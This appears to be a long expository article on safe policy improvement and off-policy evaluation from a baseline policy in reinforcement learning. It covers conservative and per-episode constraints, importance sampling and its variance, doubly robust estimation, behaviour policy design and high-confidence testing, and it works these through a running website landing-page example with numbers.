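# Safe policy improvement and evaluation from a baseline policy: what a safety constraint costs

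## Baseline policies and what it means to be safe relative to one

Safe policy improvement and evaluation is an area of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make decisions from the rewards that follow them. It deals with the common situation where an organisation already has an acceptable way of making some decision, such as a website layout, a standard treatment or a controller for a machine, and suspects that a better way exists. Finding it means trying things that may turn out worse. Researchers design methods that limit how much worse, and they work out how much extra data or time the limit requires and how much it reduces the reward.

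### Policies, values and regret

A state is the situation in which a decision is made, an action is the choice made there, and a reward is a number that measures how well things went. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. An episode is one complete run, such as a single visit to a website or a robot's walk across a room. The value of a policy π, written V(π), is its average total reward per episode.

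In many problems an action also affects which state comes next. If the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action, the problem is a Markov decision process, or MDP. A doctor who adjusts a dose every week faces something close to an MDP, because this week's dose affects the patient's condition next week. The simplest case has one state and one action per episode. It is called a bandit, after the slot machine, and its actions are called arms. *A Reduction-Based Framework for Conservative Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) treats a bandit as a one-state, one-step MDP, so the same notation covers both.

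In a bandit, the immediate reward of an action is enough to judge whether it is safe. Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020) point out in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* that an action in an MDP can be harmless when the agent takes it and still lead to states from which good performance is hard to recover, even by going back to the old policy. Any safety guarantee for an MDP therefore has to concern the value of whole policies.

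Regret measures the value lost while learning. It is the value of the best policy minus the value of the policy used, summed over all episodes so far. A learner that does not know the best policy at the outset will incur some regret, because it has to explore by trying actions whose value is uncertain. The losses tend to occur early, when the learner knows least and chooses almost at random.

### The baseline and a running example

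A baseline policy is the known policy already in use, or one that the organisation accepts as safe. Its value is V0, and the baseline gap, Δ0, is the value of the best policy minus V0. Most of the theory takes V0 as known. In *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits*, Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2016) give the usual reason, which is that the baseline is the company's current strategy, so the company has a great deal of data on how it performs. If half of a web page's 100,000 visits ended in a sale, the standard error of the estimated success rate is about 0.16 percentage points. The company may learn very little about any other page from the same records, and Kazerouni and colleagues warn that estimating the baseline's reward well does not provide a good estimate of the rest of the problem.

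A learner may know V0 without knowing the baseline policy itself. A hospital, for example, may have reliable figures on patient outcomes without knowing the probability with which its doctors choose each drug. In *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019) assume access to the policy and contrast this with earlier methods that need only its performance. Where V0 is uncertain, a learner can estimate it while it learns. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016) show in *Conservative Bandits* that, for bandits, this does not change the order of the regret.

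Wu and colleagues motivate their work with a fictional company, Zonlex, whose manager wants to experiment with the website's landing page but cannot afford to lose more than 10% of current revenue at any point. A version with round numbers is easy to follow by hand. The default page succeeds with 50% of visitors. There are ten alternatives, of which the best succeeds with 60%, and the company does not know which one that is or how bad the others are. It will tolerate a loss of one tenth of the default's performance. So V0 = 0.5, Δ0 = 0.1, and the conservatism level α, the fraction of baseline performance that the company is willing to lose, is 0.1. The bar is then (1 − 0.1) × 0.5 = 0.45 successes per visit. (Wu and colleagues simulated nearly the same case, with a default at 0.5, one alternative at 0.6 and three at 0.4.)

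A company that never leaves the default page loses 0.1 successes per visit compared with the best page, so its regret over 10,000 visits is 1,000 successes. A method of safe exploration has to have lower regret than this fully cautious policy to be worth using.

### Four guarantees that share a name

Laroche and colleagues call safety an overloaded term in reinforcement learning. Even among methods that start from a baseline, the term refers to four different requirements that are easy to confuse.

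**Safe policy improvement** concerns the policy that a method returns at the end. The method takes a fixed set of records and proposes a replacement π for the baseline, which must satisfy

Pr( V(π) ≥ V0 − ζ ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where ζ is a permitted shortfall and δ a permitted probability of error. The probability enters because the records are a random sample, which makes the policy computed from them random as well. With δ = 0.05, a method that ran on many independent sets of records would return a policy below the bar in at most one run out of twenty. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, let the user choose any bar in place of V0 − ζ, and they are careful about the word "safe": applied to a particular policy, it describes a belief given the data and is no statement about the policy itself. The shortfall needs watching too. A method with ζ = 0.05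 could replace the 50% default with a page that succeeds 45% of the time and still keep its promise.

In practice, the requirement becomes a rule for adoption. Under the rule in *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025), a new policy is adopted only if the data certify, with high probability, that it beats the baseline. In more than 2,000 simulated repetitions, the paper's learner had a wrong-adoption rate of at most 5%. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to language models in *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*. In best-of-N sampling, a model writes N answers to a prompt and a scoring function picks one. The baseline is N = 1, the model's ordinary answer, and their cautious rule moves to a larger N only if a lower confidence bound on the improvement is positive.

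The inequality does not restrict how the records are collected. Suppose the company shows each of the ten alternatives to 1,000 visitors, then adopts the one with the best record if that record is above 55.2%, and otherwise keeps the default. By Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an average strays from its true mean, a page no better than the default has less than a 0.5% chance of exceeding that threshold, so the chance that any such page among the ten does so is below 5%. The rule therefore meets the guarantee with δ = 0.05 and no shortfall, and the 60% page will almost certainly pass. But if the other nine pages succeed with only 20% of visitors, the trial produces about 2,400 successes where the default would have produced 5,000. The guarantee applies to the final policy and does not cover these losses during the trial. The usual offline setting avoids them because the records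 come from the baseline itself.

**The conservative constraint** governs performance during learning. If the learner uses policy π₁ in the first episode, π₂ in the second and so on, the constraint is

V(π₁) + … + V(πₜ) ≥ (1 − α) × t × V0 for every t,

again with high probability. A small α makes the constraint strict. In the example, the running total of expected successes must never drop below 0.45 per visit. Each visit to the default adds 0.05 more than the constraint requires, and the learner may save up this surplus, its safety budget, to spend on exploration later.

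Because the constraint must hold "for every t", the order in which the company shows its pages matters. Suppose there are 100 visits and one alternative page that never works. If the company shows the default 90 times and then the useless page 10 times, it expects 45 successes, exactly what the constraint requires at visit 100, and it is above the requirement at every earlier visit. If it shows the useless page first, the expected total at visit 100 is the same, but after ten visits it has no successes when the constraint requires 4.5. A constraint on the final total alone would permit both orders. Wu and colleagues tested their algorithm alongside an earlier one, Unbalanced MOSS, that uses this weaker kind of constraint. Unbalanced MOSS had low regret but broke the stricter constraint in the early rounds. For a company that needs cash to operate every day, that failure would matter more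 than the regret.

**The per-episode constraint** requires V(πₜ) ≥ (1 − α) × V0 in every episode t. The company that shows the default page 90 times and then the useless page 10 times satisfies the conservative constraint but violates this one in each of the last 10 episodes. If it stopped there and kept the useless page, it would also fail at safe policy improvement. Any learner that satisfies the per-episode constraint also satisfies the conservative one, because meeting the bar in every episode means meeting it in total.

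Li, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints*, argue that the stricter form is often what practitioners want. An episode may be a robot's whole walk from start to end point, and good walks last week do not make up for one that breaks the robot today. Their version sets a fixed threshold below V0, so a learner can no longer use good episodes to offset bad ones. It can still mix an untried policy with the baseline within an episode. If the company shows an untried page to each visitor with probability 0.1 and the default otherwise, the expected success rate is at least 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, even if the untried page never works.

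In work on bandits, the same idea is called a stage-wise constraint, as in Moradipari, Thrampoulidis and Alizadeh (2020), *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits*. *Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2025) applies it to a network of cooperating learners, with recommender systems as the example. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) also applies it, assuming that the learner knows the baseline's action and its reward in every round.

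**An absolute cost limit** replaces the comparison with V0. The task is to maximise reward while keeping the expected value of a second quantity, the cost, below a fixed number. An MDP with such a limit is a constrained MDP. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a language model that answers medical questions, where the reward is helpfulness and the cost is false claims. (The paper writes the limit as α, which there does not mean the conservatism level.) The baseline still serves as a starting policy that the user already knows to be within the limit.

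Suppose 2% of visitors to the default page complain and the company sets a limit of 3%. A page with a 60% success rate and an 8% complaint rate passes all three tests relative to the baseline but exceeds the limit. A blank page stays within the limit because it draws no complaints, though it also sells nothing. The two kinds of requirement overlap when the constrained quantity is the reward itself and the baseline sets the limit, and Li and colleagues treat the per-episode constraint as this special case of a constrained MDP.

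A company that never changes its default policy never performs below the baseline, so it trivially satisfies all four guarantees as long as the default respects the cost limit. A proof of safety is therefore informative only alongside a figure for regret or for the amount of data the method needs.

### Averages, measured rewards and a fixed environment

Every inequality above is about expected values. Garcelon and colleagues considered the more natural requirement that the rewards a learner actually collects keep pace with the baseline's, but used averages because they found this requirement impossible to meet. In the example, the best page fails with 40% of visitors, so even a company that already knew which page was best would have a 40% chance of zero reward after the first visit, below the required 0.45. The requirement could include an allowance for bad luck, but the allowance would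 have to grow with the square root of the number of steps, making the condition looser and looser.

Authors sometimes overlook that a constraint on expected outcomes does not rule out harm to individuals. Moradipari and colleagues write of clinical trials that experimentation under their constraint "does not cause harm to any single patient's health". The constraint supports only the weaker claim that each patient receives a therapy whose expected benefit is close to that of the standard one. A drug that helps most patients a great deal and badly injures a few can have the same average benefit as a drug that helps everyone mildly. If the injuries are the main concern, they need to be measured separately and given their own limit, and even then the limit usually applies to their expected number.

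A guarantee also covers only what somebody measures. Schweisthal and colleagues show this with best-of-N sampling on school mathematics problems. For three language models, they stored 512 answers to each of 1,319 test questions and used a reward model, a program trained to score answers, to choose among them. As N grew, the score of the chosen answer kept rising, while the share of correct answers peaked and then fell. Larger values of N would therefore still have met a guarantee based on the score after accuracy had begun to fall. A new policy can also inherit unmeasured faults from the baseline. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, note that safe policy improvement guarantees approximate improvement over a policy that its users assume to be safe, but doesn't bound how safe the result is. If the default page misleads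 customers and nobody counts the complaints, its certified replacement may mislead them just as often.

Most of the theory also assumes a stationary environment, in which the same action in the same state always has the same probabilities of leading to each outcome. Thomas and colleagues state this assumption and note that their guarantees are only approximate when it fails. They mention that firms commonly retrain their advertising policies every day for this reason. Chandak, Jordan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs*, examine what happens without this assumption. If the environment can change arbitrarily, past data place no useful bound on future performance, so no guarantee is possible.

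Even if the environment is required to change slowly, a policy's value can change substantially between consecutive episodes. Chandak and colleagues prove a bound on this change that grows with 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor, the weight of each step's reward relative to the previous step's. With γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1 per step, no policy can be worth more than 100. Yet if the next-state probabilities for each state and action change by a total of only 0.001, a policy's value can still shift by 9.9 from one episode to the next. They also construct a case that attains the bound exactly.

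Drift also makes the baseline's future performance, V0, uncertain, even with years of records. Chandak and colleagues therefore forecast the performance of both policies and replace the baseline only if the candidate's lower bound is above the baseline's upper bound. Their method requires that performance follow a smooth trend, which excludes sudden breaks such as damage to a robot, and that the drift not depend on the learner's own past actions.

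## Estimating an untried policy from the baseline's data

The most direct way to measure a new policy is to run it and average the rewards. This is on-policy evaluation, and it exposes visitors or patients to a policy that nobody has checked. Off-policy evaluation estimates the value of a target policy from records collected under a different policy, called the behaviour policy. Often the behaviour policy is the baseline and the records already exist, so the target policy can be evaluated without losing any reward. This is difficult because each record contains the reward only for the action taken, so the data don't show what a visitor who saw the default page would have done on another one.

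### Reweighting the records

Importance sampling deals with the mismatch between the two policies by counting some records more heavily than others. Take a bandit in which the target policy chooses action a with probability π(a), the behaviour policy chooses it with probability b(a), and its average reward is r(a). The importance weight of the action is π(a)/b(a). The method multiplies every recorded reward by the weight of its action and averages the results. The expected value of that average is

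Σ b(a) × [π(a)/b(a)] × r(a) = Σ π(a) × r(a) = V(π).

The behaviour probabilities cancel, so the estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over all the datasets the baseline might have produced equals the true value.

Suppose the company from the running example has been showing its default page to 90% of visitors and one alternative to the other 10%. It wants to estimate the value of a policy that would show the default to 20% and the alternative to 80%. The weights are 0.2/0.9 ≈ 0.22 for the default and 0.8/0.1 = 8 for the alternative. If the default succeeds with 50% of visitors and the alternative with 60%, then 10,000 visits would typically produce 4,500 successes on the default page and 600 on the alternative. The estimate is (4,500 × 0.2/0.9 + 600 × 8)/10,000 = 0.58, which matches the target policy's true value of 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.6.

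The cancellation works only if b(a) is above zero wherever π(a) is, a condition called coverage. If the company had shown every visitor the default page, all its records would have a weight of 0.2 and the estimate would settle at 0.10 instead of 0.58. More data would not help, and the calculation would show no sign of error. An organisation whose baseline always takes the same action therefore cannot evaluate any other action this way. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, note that operators of bandit systems often add a small amount of random exploration for this reason. Chen, Liu and Zhang (2024), in *Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation with Safety Constraint for Reinforcement Learning*, use a slightly weaker condition that also lets the behaviour policy skip an action whose reward is zero, because the missing term would have added nothing.

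The method also requires the behaviour probabilities. An organisation that knows only its baseline's value, like the hospital in the previous section, has to estimate them first, and errors in the estimates carry over into the weights.

### Longer episodes and the growth of variance

The weight of a multi-step episode is the product of the ratios π/b at each step. The probabilities of moving from one state to the next appear in both the numerator and the denominator and cancel, so the weight can be computed without knowing them.

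*Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Precup, Sutton and Singh, 2000) improved on this with a per-decision estimator. An action taken on Friday cannot affect a reward received the previous Monday, so Monday's reward should be multiplied only by the ratios up to Monday. Dropping the later ratios leaves the estimate unbiased, because each ratio averages Σ b(a) × π(a)/b(a) = 1, whatever happened before. This usually makes the estimate less noisy, though a reward in the last step is still multiplied by all the ratios.

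That product is the main weakness of importance sampling. Its mean is always 1, so its variance is its mean square minus 1. If the action probabilities are the same in every state, the mean square over a horizon of H steps is (Σ π(a)²/b(a))^H, where π is the target policy and b is the behaviour policy. With two actions, target probabilities of (0.9, 0.1) and behaviour probabilities of (0.1, 0.9), the sum is 0.81/0.1 + 0.01/0.9, or about 8.1. With target probabilities of (0.6, 0.4) and behaviour probabilities of (0.5, 0.5), it is 1.04.

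| Steps | Mean squared weight, (0.9, 0.1) against (0.1, 0.9) | Mean squared weight, (0.6, 0.4) against (0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.1 | 1.04 |
| 5 | 35,000 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 1.2 billion | 1.5 |
| 50 | 3 × 10⁴⁵ | 7.1 |

These figures determine how much data is needed if every episode earns exactly 1, so that the weights are the only source of noise. A standard error of 0.1 over ten steps then requires 48 episodes for the similar pair of policies and about 120 billion for the dissimilar pair.

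A small sample can hide the problem. With the dissimilar pair, almost every recorded episode consists mainly of actions that the target policy rarely takes, so its weight is close to zero. Rare episodes with enormous weights bring the average up to 1. In about 86% of samples of 1,000 episodes, none of these rare episodes would appear and the estimate would be below 0.01. The weights in such a sample would also vary little, so a standard error calculated from them would be tiny. *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes* reports a more visible symptom.

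In that 2026 paper, the values often grew too large for the computer's number format and turned into infinity. Its analysis suggests that by that point any conclusion deserves strong scepticism.

Jiang and Xie give the general rule that, if no single ratio exceeds C, the number of episodes needed for an error of ε grows in proportion to C^H/ε², where H is the number of steps. This growth is manageable only when C is very close to 1. Capping C at 1 + 1/H keeps C^H below 2.72 at any horizon, but over ten steps the target policy then can't take any action more than 1.1 times as often as the baseline.

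A common remedy is weighted importance sampling, which divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of episodes. A huge weight then appears in the denominator too, which dampens its effect. Precup and colleagues describe this version as often faster and more stable in practice, though biased. With a single episode, for example, the weight cancels and the estimate is the reward the baseline earned. With few effective records, the estimate leans towards the value of the policy that produced them, but this bias disappears as the data grow.

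### Models, and combining them with weights

Jiang and Xie use a simple example to show how much data the episode weights can waste. It has one state and two actions, and the recorded episodes come from choosing between the actions at random. A moderate amount of data is enough to learn the average reward of each action, and hence the value of any policy. Yet a target policy that always takes the first action matches only one recorded ten-step episode in 1,024, and importance sampling gives all the others a weight of zero. The method treats each sequence of actions as a separate case and doesn't use the fact that they all pass through the same state.

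In model-based evaluation, the analyst estimates the reward and the next-state probabilities for each state and action, then calculates what the target policy would earn in the estimated environment. A related method, fitted Q evaluation, skips the transition probabilities and estimates the value of each action directly. It starts from a guess at these values, adds each recorded reward to the guessed value of the state that followed, fits a function to these sums, and repeats with the fitted function as the new guess.

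These methods need the records to cover the states and actions that the target policy visits, which is a much weaker requirement than covering its whole episodes. In the one-state example, the target policy takes the first action twice as often as it appears in the records, and that ratio stays at 2 however long the episodes are. Marginal importance sampling also relies on this, weighting each reward by the ratio of how often the target policy and the baseline visit that state and action, without multiplying ratios across steps. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), such ratios can limit the error to polynomial growth in the horizon.

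The drawback is a risk of bias. *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* (2026) warns that a model-based estimate is unbiased only if the learned transitions are right, and that it can be optimistic where the target policy leads to situations with few records. Optimism is the more dangerous error when deciding whether to replace a baseline. The estimates from fitted Q evaluation can diverge even with unlimited data and a family of functions that contains the correct answer, according to a 1996 result by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy that Jiang and Xie recall. To rule this out, the family must also contain the correct answer to each round of fitting. Enlarging the family, the usual remedy for a poor fit, can make that condition harder to meet.

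Doubly robust estimation combines a model with importance weights. In a bandit, it begins with the model's prediction of the target policy's value and then adds the average weighted difference between recorded and predicted rewards. If q(a) is the predicted reward and b′(a) the probability that the analyst believes the behaviour policy used, the bias works out as

Σ π(a) × [b(a)/b′(a) − 1] × [r(a) − q(a)].

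The two brackets are the error in the behaviour probabilities and the error in the model. If either error is zero for every action, the bias is zero, which is why the estimator is called doubly robust. If both are small, their product is smaller still. Suppose the company's model predicts a 70% success rate for the alternative page when the true rate is 60%, and the company estimates from its logs that 11% of visitors saw the page when the true probability of showing it was 10%. The model alone would overestimate the target policy's value by 0.08, and importance sampling alone would underestimate it by about 0.04. The doubly robust estimate would be off by 0.007.

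For sequences, the estimator applies the same correction at each step, using the per-decision weights. *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proves that it is unbiased under coverage. A good model can greatly reduce the variance by shrinking the differences that the weights multiply, but the weights are still products of ratios. *What is the Long-Term Value of Reliability?* (2026) notes that when analysts cannot observe all the states that matter, the variance of generic methods, including doubly robust ones, generally grows exponentially with the horizon. Hospital records that omit something the doctors could see would be an example.

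### The best policy for collecting evaluation data

If an organisation can choose how to collect the records, running the target policy itself is not generally the best choice, even though all the weights would then be 1. A bandit example shows why.

Suppose there are n visits to divide among the actions, with a share b(a) for each. The analyst averages the rewards of each action separately and combines the averages using the target probabilities. If σ(a) is the standard deviation of the action's reward, its average has variance σ(a)²/(n × b(a)), so the variance of the whole estimate is

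(1/n) × Σ π(a)² σ(a)² / b(a).

Giving a little more of the budget to action a reduces this sum at a rate of π(a)²σ(a)²/b(a)². At the minimum, these rates must be equal for all actions, since otherwise moving some of the budget from one action to another would reduce the sum further. The best b(a) is therefore proportional to π(a) × σ(a), so an action should get more of the budget if the target policy takes it often or if its reward is noisy.

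With this allocation the variance is (Σ πσ)²/n, and with the target policy's own proportions it is Σ πσ²/n. The difference is 1/n times the variance of σ among actions drawn from the target policy, so it is zero only if those actions are equally noisy. For the two web pages, success rates of 50% and 60% give standard deviations of 0.50 and 0.49, and the best allocation would lower the variance by less than a hundredth of one percent. The gain can be much larger. *ReVar* (Mukherjee, Hanna and Nowak, 2022) tests a case where the target policy takes a low-variance action (variance 0.01) 95% of the time and a noisy one (variance 20) 5% of the time. In a single state with these figures, the best allocation takes the noisy action in 70% of trials and needs about a tenth as much data as the target policy's proportions for the same accuracy.

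When actions are taken in sequence, the design must also account for reward variance in the states they lead to. In an example from *ReVar*, the target policy chooses equally often between two first actions with reward variances of 400 and 600. A rule based only on these variances would take the first action 45% of the time. The correct share is about 53%, because the first action leads to a state with a reward variance of 400, while the second leads to one with a variance of 4. The exact formula holds for tree-shaped problems, in which only one path leads to each state.

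Nobody knows the variances in advance, so the ReVar algorithm estimates them as it collects data, and it uses high estimates so that it tries uncertain actions. For deterministic trees with known transitions, Mukherjee and colleagues prove that the gap between its squared error and the ideal design's shrinks in proportion to n^(−3/2), faster than the error itself, which shrinks as 1/n. In simulations on a four-level tree, ReVar's error eventually matched the ideal design's, while running the target policy gave a much higher error.

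The best design depends on the estimator. If the analyst multiplies individual rewards by importance weights instead of averaging each action separately, *Behaviour Policy Optimization* (Goodall, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2025) gives a different optimum for fixed rewards, in which each action's probability is proportional to its target probability times the size of its reward. Suppose two actions always give rewards of 1 and 9 and the target policy chooses each with probability 0.5, so its value is 5. The optimum takes them with probabilities 0.1 and 0.9. The weighted rewards are then 5 × 1 and 5/9 × 9, both equal to 5, so a single trial gives the exact answer. But calculating these probabilities requires knowing both rewards, which is already enough to calculate the value.

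In *Data-Efficient Policy Evaluation Through Behavior Policy Search*, Hanna, Thomas and colleagues (2017) start with the target policy as the behaviour policy and adjust it after each batch of episodes to reduce the variance of the estimate. When they evaluated a half-trained policy in a small grid world, 100 episodes from the improved behaviour policy gave a mean squared error 85% lower than 100 episodes from the target policy. For a fully trained policy, whose rewards varied less, the reduction was 31%. The method helps most when the target policy occasionally takes an action with very large consequences. Changing the actions gains little if all the randomness comes from the environment.

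None of these designs account for the harm that data collection can do to the people subjected to it. The noisiest action may also be the most harmful. A later section adds a safety constraint to the same problem.

### The cost of collecting data passively

Estimating the value of a given policy is easier than finding a good one. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that evaluation requires data covering only the states and actions that the policy reaches. Finding the best policy requires data on what that policy does, which nobody knows beforehand.

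In *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, Xiao, Lee and colleagues (2021) study the case where an organisation fixes a logging policy before collecting data, perhaps because a safety board has to approve it, and may not change it in response to what it observes. They prove that even with the best logging policy, finding a policy within ε of the best takes on the order of A^min(S−1,H)/ε² episodes in the worst case, for S states, A actions and H steps.

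The proof uses a chain of states. In each state, one action moves forward along the chain and every other action leads to a dead end. The only reward comes from taking the right action in the last state, and its average is either slightly positive or slightly negative. Choosing well requires knowing which, and that takes on the order of 1/ε² observations of the reward. A logging policy that picks actions uniformly produces such an observation in only one episode out of A^H on average. The formula depends on the number of states because the chain can use all of them except one, which is needed for the dead end.

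With 4 actions, 11 states and 10 steps, the bound is 4¹⁰/ε², or about 1.05 million/ε² episodes, ignoring constants. A learner that can sample any state and action, as in a simulator, needs on the order of SAH³/ε² samples, which is 44,000/ε² here. That result is for discounted problems, with H standing for 1/(1 − γ). It also counts single steps rather than episodes, so the real gap is wider than the difference between the two numbers. Learners that actively explore a real system cannot jump to any state, but they can also learn from a polynomial number of samples. On the chain, for example, a learner that remembers which action moved it forward can repeat that action and experiment only at the next link, so it needs at most three failures per link, or about 30 in all, to find the way to the end.

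Two corollaries matter particularly to an organisation with a baseline. First, uniform logging gives the smallest worst-case bound, and any other fixed policy makes it larger. If a baseline takes the required action only 5% of the time in each state of the chain, 4¹⁰ becomes 20¹⁰, about 10 trillion. Second, Xiao and colleagues show that for discounted problems the exponential bound remains even if the logging policy is already within 2ε of the best. The reward at the end of the chain may be worth only 2ε, so a policy that never reaches it can be nearly optimal and still provide no information about it.

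This is a worst case that several kinds of structure rule out. The exponent is small if episodes are short. With one step, the problem is a bandit, where passive and active collection are about equally effective, and with two steps and four actions, the bound is only 16/ε². The exponent is also small if there are few states, even when episodes are long. If the logging policy reaches every state and action with probability at least d, earlier results cited by Xiao and colleagues put the requirement at about H³/(d × ε²) episodes. For ten steps and d = 0.01, that is 100,000/ε², but in the chain d is only about one in a million.

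Xiao and colleagues also criticise how researchers test offline methods. They found that promising results almost always came from data collected by a noisy version of a near-optimal policy, a setup they call unrealistic. But an organisation with a good baseline and a little random exploration may have roughly this kind of data. It can hope for improvements close to its current policy, whereas the bound concerns finding the best policy wherever it lies. Safe policy improvement is a weaker goal, since a method may return the baseline when there is too little data.

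### Off-policy evaluation in 2025 and 2026

No single estimator has become the standard. The medical study mentioned above reports four (model-based simulation, fitted Q evaluation, weighted importance sampling and a weighted doubly robust estimate) because each trades bias against variance differently. Agreement among them is only partly reassuring, since all four use the same records and have the same gaps in coverage. *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments* (2026) treats the choice between estimators as a research problem.

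Estimating an untried policy's value is difficult partly because there is no correct answer to check against. *Generative Policy Improvement from Observational Data* (2026) points out that the true value depends on outcomes that ordinary logs do not contain, so researchers validate their methods on synthetic or partly synthetic data. An estimator that does well there may do worse on a hospital's records, and the hospital would have no easy way to find out. Automation does not remove this problem, whether it uses language-model agents to rewrite and tune the code of off-policy estimators, as in *GrowthHacker* (2025), or networks trained in advance on many artificial data sets, as in *Prior-Data Fitted Networks for In-Context Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026).

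The range of applications has widened. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) deals with retrieval systems, and *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) applies marginal importance sampling to records of AI agents' actions in operation. The audits still have the old limitation. If the target policy often visits situations that are rare in the logs, the weights are large and the estimate is imprecise.

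Methods for choosing the behaviour policy have become more practical for organisations to use. In *Efficient Policy Evaluation with Offline Data Informed Behavior Policy Design*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023) derive a formula for a behaviour policy that reduces variance, and learn the policy from existing data without a model of the environment. Goodall and colleagues apply the idea during learning, when the target policy keeps changing, and report sample efficiency at least as good as that of two standard algorithms, and often better. Behaviour policies tuned in a simulator can produce high variance when the real system behaves differently. In *Robust Data-Collection Policy Learning for Low-Variance Online Policy Evaluation*, Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026) therefore choose the policy with the lowest variance under the worst plausible simulator error. In their experiments, it was less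 sensitive to such errors than earlier designs.

Another response is to consider only policies close to the status quo, where the variance is easier to control. *What is the Long-Term Value of Reliability?* belongs to a recent line of work that does this. This suggests that an organisation with a baseline could evaluate a small change first, collect data under the changed policy if the estimate is good, and then use that data to evaluate the next change.

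## Testing a new policy before it replaces the baseline

A promising estimate alone does not justify switching to an untried policy. A company that adopted every candidate whose estimate exceeded the baseline's value would adopt roughly half of the candidates that are exactly as good as the baseline and nearly half of those that are slightly worse. With a safety test, the company switches only when the data would be very unlikely if the candidate were worse than the baseline.

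### One candidate and one test

High-confidence policy improvement, the method of Thomas and colleagues, starts from recorded episodes, a bar that the new policy must clear and a permitted error probability δ. It has four steps:

1. Put a fifth of the episodes in a training set and the rest in a test set.
2. Use the training set to find one candidate policy.
3. Use the test set and importance weights to compute a lower confidence bound on the candidate's value, a number that the true value exceeds with probability at least 1 − δ.
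4. Adopt the candidate if the bound reaches the bar. Otherwise return "No Solution Found" and keep the baseline.

The guarantee holds because a candidate whose true value is below the bar is adopted only if its bound is at or above the bar. The bound is then higher than the true value, which happens with probability at most δ. This is true however the search in step 2 works, because the search ends before anyone looks at the test set. A poor search can miss improvements, but it doesn't weaken the guarantee.

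The proof fails if the same data are used for both the search and the test. Thomas and colleagues give the example of a search that tests two policies on all the data and returns one that passes. Its error rate can be as high as 2δ, because either policy could pass wrongly. If twenty pages are all slightly worse than the default and each is tested on separate visitors with a 5% error rate, the chance that at least one passes could be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Dividing δ by the number of candidates solves the problem for a short list, but a search over continuous policy parameters may compare thousands of policies and will favour those that scored well on the data by chance.

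For each policy, the search in step 2 uses the training set to predict the lower bound on a test set of the actual size. It then picks the policy with the highest estimated value among those predicted to pass. With few episodes, this tends to select a policy that looks excellent on the training set but fails the test. Thomas and colleagues reduce the problem by mixing each policy with the baseline. They choose the proportions by cross-validation, fitting on part of the training set and checking on the rest. With equal proportions, an action that the baseline takes 40% of the time has a probability between 20% and 70% in the mixture.

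### How many visits the test needs

In the running example, suppose the company wants 95% confidence that the page with a 60% success rate beats the default's 50%. If it shows the page to n visitors, Hoeffding's inequality gives the lower bound

average success rate − √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

If the average is 0.6, its lower bound is at least 0.5 when √(ln(20)/(2n)) is at most 0.1, which requires n ≥ ln(20)/(2 × 0.1²), or about 150 visits.

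Now suppose the company uses records from a baseline that already shows this page to 5% of visitors. Visits to this page have an importance weight of 1/0.05 = 20, and all other visits have a weight of zero. Each weighted reward is therefore 20 after a success on the page and 0 otherwise, and the average is still 0.6. The range of the rewards is 20 times wider, and the number of visits needed under Hoeffding's inequality grows with the square of the range, so the company needs 400 × 150 = 60,000 records.

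Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range, so it allows for the possibility that half the values are 0 and half are 20. In fact 97% of them are 0. Bernstein's inequality also uses the variance σ², which here is 0.03 × 20² − 0.6² = 11.64, compared with a worst case of 100. The requirement falls to

n = ln(20) × (2σ² + 2 × 20 × 0.1/3) / 0.1² ≈ 7,400.

The company doesn't know the variance, which depends on the success rate it is trying to measure. Thomas and colleagues use an inequality that relies on an estimate of the variance from the records, which raises the figure to about 11,800.

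| Data | Inequality | Total visits | Visits that showed the page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the candidate | Hoeffding | 150 | 150 |
| Baseline's records | Hoeffding | 60,000 | 3,000 |
| Baseline's records | Bernstein, known variance | 7,400 | 370 |
| Baseline's records | Bernstein, estimated variance | 11,800 | 590 |

All these figures assume that the measured average is exactly 0.6. In practice, the average falls below that about half the time, and the page then fails the test. By Hoeffding's inequality, the company would need about four times as much data to pass in 95% of cases, or 600 visits with the candidate and 240,000 records from the baseline.

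Running the candidate exposes 150 visitors to a page that nobody has checked. If the page never works, the company loses about 75 sales. Using existing records instead avoids this loss. But if the company has to wait for new records and the candidate is better, it loses 0.1 sales on each visit under the baseline. That adds up to 6,000 sales over 60,000 visits, or 740 over 7,400, far more than the 75 or so at risk in the trial.

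Part of the gap comes from the estimator. The 5% of visitors who saw the page are a random sample, so the company could average their results and apply Hoeffding's inequality. That requires about 150 such visitors, or about 3,000 records in total. This method helps little with long episodes, because so few match the candidate's every action.

### Results of high-confidence policy improvement

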